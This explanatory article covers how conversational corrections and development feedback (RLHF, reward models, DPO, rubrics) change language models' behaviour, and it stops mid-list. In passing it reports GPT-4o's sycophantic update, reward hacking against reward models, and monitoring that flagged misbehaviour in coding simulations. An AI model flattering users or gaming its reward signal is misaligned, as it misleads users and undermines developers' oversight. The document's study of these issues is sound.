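# Steering language models by human feedback in conversation and in training

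## What are the two ways human feedback changes a language model's behaviour?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write their answers. People react to those answers by complaining, asking for another try, pressing a thumbs-down button or choosing between two drafts, and their reactions can change what a model writes in two ways. A user can correct the model during a conversation, which changes its next answers but not the model itself. People can also judge its answers while a developer is training it, and the developer can use those judgements to change the model for everybody.

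Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, distinguished two kinds of human feedback by whether it changes the model's internal numbers. When a person keeps rewording a request in conversation, those numbers generally stay the same. When people supply scores, rankings or suggestions for training, the developer uses them to adjust the numbers. Here, "conversation feedback" means anything a user says or does in reaction to an answer while using the model. "Development feedback" means the judgements, rankings or example answers that a developer collects to train a model.

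### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

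The probabilities depend on a very large collection of numbers, the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes on examples. The first and largest round, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model predicts text well but, as Anthropic notes, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore continue with fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. One kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the answers that people prefer more probable. After release, the weights normally stay fixed while people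 use the model.

Anything a user wants to tell the model has to go into its context, the text it reads before it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this text to a "working memory" and gives a current limit of up to a million tokens for Anthropic's models. A chatbot's context usually opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. The rest of the context consists of the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any documents or notes that the software adds.

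All of this fits in one expression:

*P*(answer | context, weights)

Apart from the settings that govern how the software picks tokens, the probability that a language model gives a particular answer depends only on its weights and the context. Researchers call the rule that assigns probabilities to answers in each context the model's policy. Human feedback can change the model's behaviour through a correction in conversation, which changes the context, or through training, which changes the weights.

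### A complaint enters the context

An example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), shows both ways. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model answers that YES, water is wet, and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

The model keeps no running record of the exchange, so its input at every turn, as Anthropic describes the process, is the whole conversation so far plus the new message. The context for the next answer therefore contains the original instruction, the answer that ignored it and the complaint. This added text makes a bare "YES" a much more probable answer than before. This is called in-context learning, a change in a model's answers caused by its context, with no change to its weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that models often correct their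 answers in this way, whether the user objects to the format, reports an error in generated code or asks for another tone.

"Learning" is a loose term for this, because the model retains nothing after the conversation. The complaint stays in the context, so it will probably still affect the answer if the user next asks whether ice is wet. But a new conversation the next morning starts again from the system prompt, and the model is as likely as ever to write a full sentence. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point generally, stating that without a lasting update, the adaptation stays confined to the current dialogue.

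A user's complaint may stop affecting the model before the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that a chat interface can drop the oldest text first once the context is full, and that software can replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. The complaint then remains in the context only if the summary includes it. Accuracy and recall also decline as the context grows, an effect Anthropic's documentation calls "context rot".

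An ordinary user's complaint affects only the conversation it appears in, but a product's developer can make a change of context last longer and reach more people. The product can save a note that this user wants one-word answers and insert it into later conversations, which is a form of external memory. The developer can also add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to keep to any fixed set of answers the user specifies. That sentence enters every conversation in the product, so it changes the model's behaviour for millions of people without changing its weights.

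### The same complaint enters a dataset

Suppose the service saves the conversation and the developer may train on it. The complaint alone is of little use for training because it is neither a finished answer nor a score, so a person or program has to work out what it implies. A person might write down the answer the model should have given, "YES", and the developer might fine-tune on that. Or a rater might compare "YES" with "YES, water is wet." and mark the first as better. Either way, training shifts the weights so that "YES" becomes more probable when the context holds *only the original question*. This is harder than producing "YES" in the conversation, where the context also included the complaint.

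A developer who trains a model on feedback about the water question wants the later model to follow required formats in general, and the difficulty is deciding how broadly the feedback should apply. Li and colleagues propose deciding this by comparing the feedback with the original task. If the feedback concerns a requirement that every fully valid answer had to meet, they treat it as a fix that belongs in the model's default behaviour. If it selects among answers that were all valid, they treat it as a refinement to apply only under the right conditions. If it gives no reliable direction, for instance because the user has moved on to an unrelated request, they want no positive update from it.

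The complaint about water is a fix by this test, since the first message asked for YES or NO. If the user had only asked whether water is wet, and then complained that one word would do, the complaint would look much the same but would express one person's taste on one occasion. A model that took it as a general rule would start giving one-word answers to people who wanted an explanation.

A developer also has reason to test the new version before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company at the time ran candidate models on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff spend time talking to them, checked them for safety and then tried them on a small number of users. Both training and testing take time. In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness,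 roughly one every ten weeks. New versions still come as separate launches. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), for example, give 9 November 2026 as the launch date of Claude Fable 5.2. A user whose complaint contributed to such a version would have to wait for its release like everyone else.

### Speed, reach and ways back

The table sets an ordinary user's correction beside feedback that a developer uses in training.

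| | Correction in conversation | Feedback used in training |
|---|---|---|
| When does it take effect? | At the next answer | When the developer releases a new version, often weeks or months later |
| How long does it last? | As long as it stays in the context, usually until the conversation ends | Until further training or another version changes the behaviour again |
| Whom does it affect? | The user who gave it | Everyone who uses the new version |
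| Who gives it? | Any user, unprompted | People whom the developer asks for judgements or answers, and sometimes users whose reactions it collects |
| Does anyone check the change first? | No | The developer normally tests the new version before release |
| How can people undo it? | The user withdraws it or starts a new conversation | The developer restores an earlier version or trains the model again |

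Changing a model's system prompt can be faster than replacing its weights, as an episode in April 2025 showed. On Friday 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, which quickly mitigated much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Training a new set of weights would presumably have taken much longer.

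The same episode shows the drawback of a change that reaches many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default could not suit all their preferences. The update had also done broadly well in the company's tests, so testing by the developer gives less assurance than a table entry suggests.

Corrections in conversation are unchecked, but this matters less because their effects are so limited. A user who insists that water is dry may talk the model into agreeing, but only that user gets the wrong answer. If the developer trains on that insistence, the error can spread to people who never saw the conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise this danger about their own training method. Users could reward evasive or misleading answers through repeated interaction, and the method does not by itself distinguish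 benign from hostile signals.

### Why connect them at all

Training on users' corrections carries these risks, but a developer that relies instead on raters it chooses and instructs can only ask them about situations it has thought of. After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that it "can't predict every issue" and that real-world use helps it spot the subtler ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

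Users, by contrast, bring their own tasks. Someone who runs code that a model wrote finds out whether it works, and often pastes the error message back into the chat. No developer had to devise that test or pay anyone to carry it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that serving users now takes more computing power than training does, and that the information in those exchanges is "typically discarded". The YES-or-NO complaint is an example of this waste. The user has identified the fault exactly, and the model can probably act on the correction at once, but the next person with the same request gets the same unwanted sentence and has to complain again.

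The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts collecting user feedback after release, and making updates based on it, as an ordinary stage of development. But learning that people generally dislike wordy answers is very different from turning individual corrections into better weights, and the evidence on whether that can work is mixed. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, all four scored 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points higher on a test of following instructions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models learn every night from simulated users' reactions. In a customer-service setting, 80% of what the models learned from was failed work for which the customer had thanked them.

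For a correction in conversation to make a later model better, that model must do more than give the right reply about water. It should answer with one word when a different user asks for TRUE or FALSE in a new conversation with no complaint in it, and it should still explain when somebody asks why water feels wet.

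## How does feedback given during development change a model?

Developers can make a lasting change to a model without waiting for complaints. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pay people to write example answers and judge the model's own. Developers now also use programs and other models for some of the judging.

### Showing the model what to write

RLHF usually begins with demonstrations. People write good answers to a set of prompts (the texts the model has to respond to), and the developer trains the model to reproduce these answers token by token, much as in pre-training. This is called supervised fine-tuning. For the YES-or-NO question about water, the demonstration would be "YES".

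Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that a model trained by imitation can learn to copy good summaries without anyone having defined what makes a summary good. RLHF instead tries to recover the goal behind people's judgements, on the assumption that a numerical score can express it, and then trains the model towards that goal. RLHF also has a practical advantage, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, most people can say which of two poems they like better, even if they couldn't write a decent one on demand.

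### Turning comparisons into a score

The developer next has the fine-tuned model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. Some rating screens offer finer grades. An early one at Anthropic had eight, but the developers reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser for training, which leaves at most one bit of information per comparison. As Lambert explains, the winner only has to be better than the other answers shown, and a model can learn from a well-judged pair even if both answers are wrong.

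Training involves far more answers than people could judge one by one, so the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which can then score any answer. This is often the fine-tuned language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

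Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as r_A − r_B grows.

Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average. For one comparison,

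loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r_preferred is the score of the answer the rater chose, r_rejected is the score of the other, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model gives "YES" a score of 2 and "YES, water is wet." a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer "YES". If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers the full sentence, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The unexpected judgement also changes the scores more, moving the gap in proportion to 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the expected one.

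Only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

The formula also assumes that one number per answer can account for people's choices. Lambert doubts this in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course. People's preferences shift over time and with the wording of the question, and they can be circular. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A single number also has to combine accuracy, tone, length and format, along with any influence the rating screen had on people's choices.

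### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers which did better than expected become more probable. No person judges these answers. The algorithm tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts and over the answers the model writes:

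r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

- x is the prompt and y is an answer to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model now in training gives to y after reading x. The letter π stands for its policy.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
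- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

The term after the minus sign penalizes drift from the reference policy. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. The bare "YES" would then score 2 − 0.23 = 1.77, still well above the full sentence. If it became a hundred times as likely, the penalty would be 0.46. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus, but the average penalty is never negative, because the log ratio averaged over everything the model writes is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference.

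A developer needs the penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model close to text that the reward model scores accurately, and prevents it from settling on one high-scoring answer for everything. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

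One good reason to begin with demonstrations is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes. If the model never writes a bare "YES", that answer never gets a score and nothing pushes the weights towards it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied a simplified setting with automatically checked answers and found that success depends on whether the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

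### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome, with several models in play and a great deal of text to generate during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

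The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model wrote the full sentence about water 99 times for every bare "YES", and "YES" scored 1 higher, the ideal policy would write "YES" about 220 times for every full sentence.

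Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting what remains into the loss from the previous step, with the policy in training, π, in place of π_best, gives

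loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_A|x) / π_ref(y_A|x) ) − β log( π(y_B|x) / π_ref(y_B|x) ) )

where y_A is the answer the rater preferred and y_B is the other. The score r has disappeared. What plays its part is how much likelier each answer has become since training began.

At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "YES" and halves that of the full sentence, the gap becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The method gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. This weighting matters because a simpler version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

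In experiments on models with up to six billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as good as the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising, and answering single messages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. A drawback of basic DPO is that the model writes nothing new during training and learns from pairs of answers collected earlier. According to Lambert, preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning here that the answers came from the model being trained or a close relative. Pairs from an unrelated model may correct faults that the model being trained does not have.

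### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-known early use of the full method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that was good at continuing text but poor at doing what people asked. The study is old for this field, but it describes the people who judged the model's outputs in unusual detail.

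The feedback came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

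The researchers told the labelers to work out what the user wanted, to skip a prompt if that was very unclear, and to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. The labelers were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

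| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Mostly the contractors | A written answer |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Mostly OpenAI's customers | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | OpenAI's customers | Nothing, since the reward model did the scoring |

A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the reward model learned from many more than 33,000 comparisons, and from several hundred thousand if most prompts yielded all their pairs. Reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor could. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the researchers split them into groups and trained reward models on some of the groups, the models' predictions were right 72.4% of the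 time for contractors in those groups and 69.6% for the rest.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These contractors had helped to train InstructGPT, but a separate group from the same suppliers, who had produced no training data, preferred it at about the same rate. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pre-training had taken.

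Training on human feedback had some unwanted effects on InstructGPT. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model could have learned to score such answers highly. InstructGPT also got worse at some standard language tests, although mixing pre-training text into the last stage of training recovered most of the loss.

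### What developers do now

The 2026 documents from the largest developers say much less about raters, but they show that developers now also use many other sources of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that fine-tuning was aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a public document of principles for how the model should behave. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) adds that Claude itself uses the document to write conversations and answers, and to rank possible responses, for training later versions. Claude thus does part of the work that contractors did for InstructGPT.

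Anthropic has used AI raters since 2023. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes a model that first criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and then learned by reinforcement from an AI's choice of the less harmful answer. People wrote these general principles but did not judge whether individual answers were harmless. Anthropic found the model both more helpful and more harmless than one it had trained with RLHF. More recently, the company reported that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, and combining the two seemed to work best.

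OpenAI also trains its models to follow written rules. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning allows them to follow the company's guidelines and policies. The card attributes improvements in the model's behavior to changes at many points, from the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

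For some tasks a developer needs no rater. *RubricHub* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is right. A few lines of code can likewise check whether the response to the YES-or-NO instruction is one of the two permitted words, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Lambert describes a similar way to make comparisons, in which a developer runs a prompt with and without an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and prefers the answer that obeys it. These methods work only where there is a definite right answer or a rule that a program can test, so they don't work for the question of why water feels wet.

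Developers increasingly use rubrics for such open-ended questions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for one prompt, each naming an aspect of a good answer. A separate model, the judge, uses the rubric to assess the answer. For the question about wetness, the criteria might be that the answer explains the sensation, invents no facts and suits someone who knows no physics. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and human preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. It notes that few researchers have been able to compare the two in expert fields, because there is little data in which the same experts supplied both.

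General rubrics can be poor predictors of which answer people prefer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested rubrics on long research reports that people had compared in pairs. General rubrics written by people predicted the preferred report at close to chance. Rubrics that a model generated for each question did much better, and the best came from a model trained on human comparisons. People's preferences thus train the model that writes the rubrics, which are then used to train the one that writes the reports.

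People also take part in development more directly. Anthropic's system card reports that workers from outside data platforms select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models, and data created by the company and its suppliers, some of it with experienced professionals to represent real office work. Lambert notes that, apart from preferences, the main demand is now for people who can write prompts or handle tasks at the limit of what models can do. A small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers often throw out much of the early material.

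People outside the companies don't know how much of the judging humans still do. Lambert found no published ratio of human to AI preference data for the latest models, and no open model whose makers had released all of their human preference data and the method of collecting it. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing the source of its new human-made data and the workers' instructions, pay, location and protections.

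### What control over the questions makes possible

A developer that runs its own feedback process can choose what to ask raters about, including rare but serious situations that no user has encountered yet. It can also show raters several answers to one prompt, whereas a user normally sees only one and cannot say whether another would have been better. InstructGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and a shared chat room where the researchers settled difficult cases. An ordinary user has no one to ask about such cases and no reason to weigh harm to a third party as methodically.

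Control also makes the results easier to test. Ouyang and colleagues tested their model on prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training, so it could not do well just by having seen similar requests from the same people. Large developers now test much more than whether people prefer a model's answers. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an evaluation of its conduct before allowing general internal use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

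### What raters cannot see

Suppose somebody asks a model for a short email to a landlord about broken heating. A rater can tell which of two drafts is clearer and more polite, but can't tell that this is the user's fourth email, that the landlord ignored the polite ones, or that the user has a newborn baby. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, had to guess each user's intention from the text alone and could guess wrong.

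One remedy would be to let the person who writes a prompt also judge the answers. But that person may reward answers that agree with them and so encourage sycophancy, an objection Lambert traces to a question from John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT. Having someone else judge reduces that temptation, but it also takes the judgement away from the person who knows what the answer was for. Lambert considers it still an open question whether paid raters' choices carry over to the product's users.

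Raters also tend to judge only one moment of an exchange. Chaudhari and colleagues simplify the theory of RLHF to a single prompt and answer, and in practice developers normally collect a preference only on the last message of a conversation. A clarifying question can look worse than a confident guess to raters who don't see how the conversation continues. Quick judgements can also be biased. According to Lambert, raters can favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting or an appealing opening, and the reward model can transfer these biases to the final model.

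The consequences of an answer are even harder to judge. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether each answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They asked about visible features instead, such as whether the text was violent or denigrated a protected group. Automatic tests can detect some consequences during training, such as a program crashing. But someone has to write the test beforehand, and the developer can't write one that checks whether the heating came back on after the landlord email.

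## How well do models use feedback in a conversation, and can training improve this?

In a conversation, a user can tell the model things a rater cannot know, such as that this is their fourth email to a landlord. How much this helps depends on how well the model uses the information.

### What a correction changes

Let x be the user's request, y₁ the model's first answer and f the user's feedback. The weights, and with them the policy π, stay the same, but the model now draws its next answer from

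π(y | x, y₁, f)

instead of π(y|x). The correction works if the longer context makes a good answer probable enough.

The model often needs its first answer in the context to follow feedback such as "make it shorter". But everything in the context can influence the next answer, including the mistake the user wants to remove.

The model also has to work out what the user means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate this from carrying out the request:

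P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation so far, R is a possible answer, and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. P(I|C) is the weight the model in effect gives to intention I, and P(R|I) is the chance that it writes R given that intention. If a model gives the right intention a weight of 0.6 and can carry it out 95% of the time, it will satisfy the user about 57% of the time, assuming the wrong intentions never produce an acceptable answer. The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that once the intention is settled, the rest of the conversation no longer affects the answer.

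*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model misreading feedback. Two leading proprietary models each gave a long explanation of why a statement about the price of a pencil followed from a passage, and the user replied "be concise". One model rewrote its explanation in a few sentences. The other said it would keep its answers short from now on, but didn't shorten the explanation. "Be concise" could mean either, but a user who has just received a long explanation almost certainly wants a shorter one.

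### How often a correction works

A model asked to revise an answer may fix it even if the user doesn't say what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) therefore compares models' revisions with and without the user's complaint. It uses 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out those that seemed to express only one user's taste. The complaint helped both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Gemini fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen did so in 53% and 26%.

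These percentages are rough, because another model judged whether each problem was gone. On the real complaints, its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second experiment, the researchers planted a known error in each answer, and agreement was much higher (0.81). The large model fixed 95.6% of these errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

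On hard questions, however, models don't make full use of even excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on every question they got wrong. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, and had to point out the error without revealing the answer. This worked far better than only telling models they were wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than with the simpler feedback. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the models levelled off below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback.

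Jiang and colleagues then had a model classify, by cause, the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after the last round. Bad feedback explained some errors, but in 63% to 100% of them, depending on the question set, the feedback was clear and accurate and Claude failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications.

Some of this failure was repetition. On multiple-choice questions, a model could eventually find the answer by eliminating the options it had already tried, but the models often repeated the same one or two. Forcing them to give new answers raised their scores but did not close the gap. The researchers found no single cause. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would resist correction, nor did the topic's familiarity or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions.

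### Why long conversations go wrong

A user may give feedback several messages into a conversation, or reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of the second case. The test splits complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one piece per message. For example, one problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

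Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it was given all at once. The models kept about 95% of their score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so rewording does not explain the drop. Their best attempts became only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, produced a full solution too early and then relied on it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they probably overlook corrections most often in the middle of a long conversation.

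Repeating the user's messages recovered only part of the accuracy lost by giving the model information in pieces. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks when it got the pieces as a list, and 59.1% when it got them one by one. When the user ended the one-by-one conversation by repeating every piece, the score rose to 76.6%. That last message contained the same information as the list, so the earlier conversation must account for the remaining 14-point gap. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore do better to put everything into one message in a new chat than to keep correcting the model.

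Newer models still have the problem, though to different degrees. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, scoring answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.14 when the instruction came in pieces, Grok 4.5's by 0.16 and the older GPT-4o's by 0.19. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B each lost a little over 0.2. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's ability on a single message is a poor guide to how much its score will drop in conversation.

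Tests with other material show similar declines. *MARS-Bench* (2025), which is built on sports events, split the same content across 1, 10 or 20 exchanges, and most models did worse as the number grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the few exceptions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' series of questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may have occurred because follow-up questions are harder, not because they came later in a conversation.

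Li and colleagues tested how much a model's own earlier answers harm its final one by replacing each earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Some of these changes may be chance, because the same model can give a different answer on a second run. But in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the old answers raised the score by 0.36 more than running the last step again. Without the old answers, models did much better at calling software functions but worse at programming, perhaps because new code often has to build on earlier code.

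Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found the same mixture in real conversations. One user asked for code to group data with UMAP and later asked for a different method, writing "use t-SNE instead". The model wrote a correct program when its old code was left out of the context, but when the old code was included, it kept a setting that suited only UMAP, which caused a bug. The user's instruction was clear, so the model probably didn't misunderstand it.

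Liu and colleagues nevertheless think misunderstanding is the main cause. In their view, a model interprets a vague remark as the average user would mean it, and may take a user's silence about a wrong guess as approval. They had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, using rules it had drawn from a few earlier failures. The model doing the task received only that request. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% on complete instructions and 48.5% on divided ones, and rewriting raised the second score to 72.6%. With GPT-4o-mini, rewriting added 20 points, compared with 3 for a memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation.

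Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks the information needed to settle what the user meant. This argument is unconvincing for the test they used, because the simulated user has supplied every piece of information by the last message, and Laban and colleagues showed that models do well when given those pieces in a list. Rewriting also hides the model's old answers from the model doing the task, so its success fits either explanation. The argument is stronger for real conversations, where users never supply some of the information.

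### Training a model to use feedback

A developer might train the model to get more answers right the first time, so that users need fewer corrections, or to respond better to each correction. Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused on responding better to corrections, which they treat as a skill that can be trained separately.

They first measured how well existing models use feedback. Each model acted as a student on four sets of hard tasks: HardMath2 (applied mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), Codeforces (competitive programming) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning problems). When the student got a problem wrong, a second model acted as teacher. The teacher had access to private information, such as the solution, and gave guidance without revealing the answer. The student then tried again, and the exchange continued for several rounds.

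The researchers measured the share of problems solved by the end of each round. The larger Gemini 2.5 models generally did better than the smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HardMath2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started almost level and GPT-5 pulled ahead as they received feedback, so they differed in more than their initial ability. All the models left many problems unsolved. Since a solved problem still counts as solved in later rounds, the score can't fall, and some of the improvement may come from having more tries.

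To find out whether the teacher gave the answers away, the researchers searched its messages for the solution and had a model check whether any message revealed it. Together, the two checks flagged 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models.

Their training method is called Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL2F, and uses the same kind of conversation:

1. The student attempts a problem and a program checks the answer.
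2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher explains what went wrong without giving the solution.
3. The student tries again, with the whole conversation in its context.
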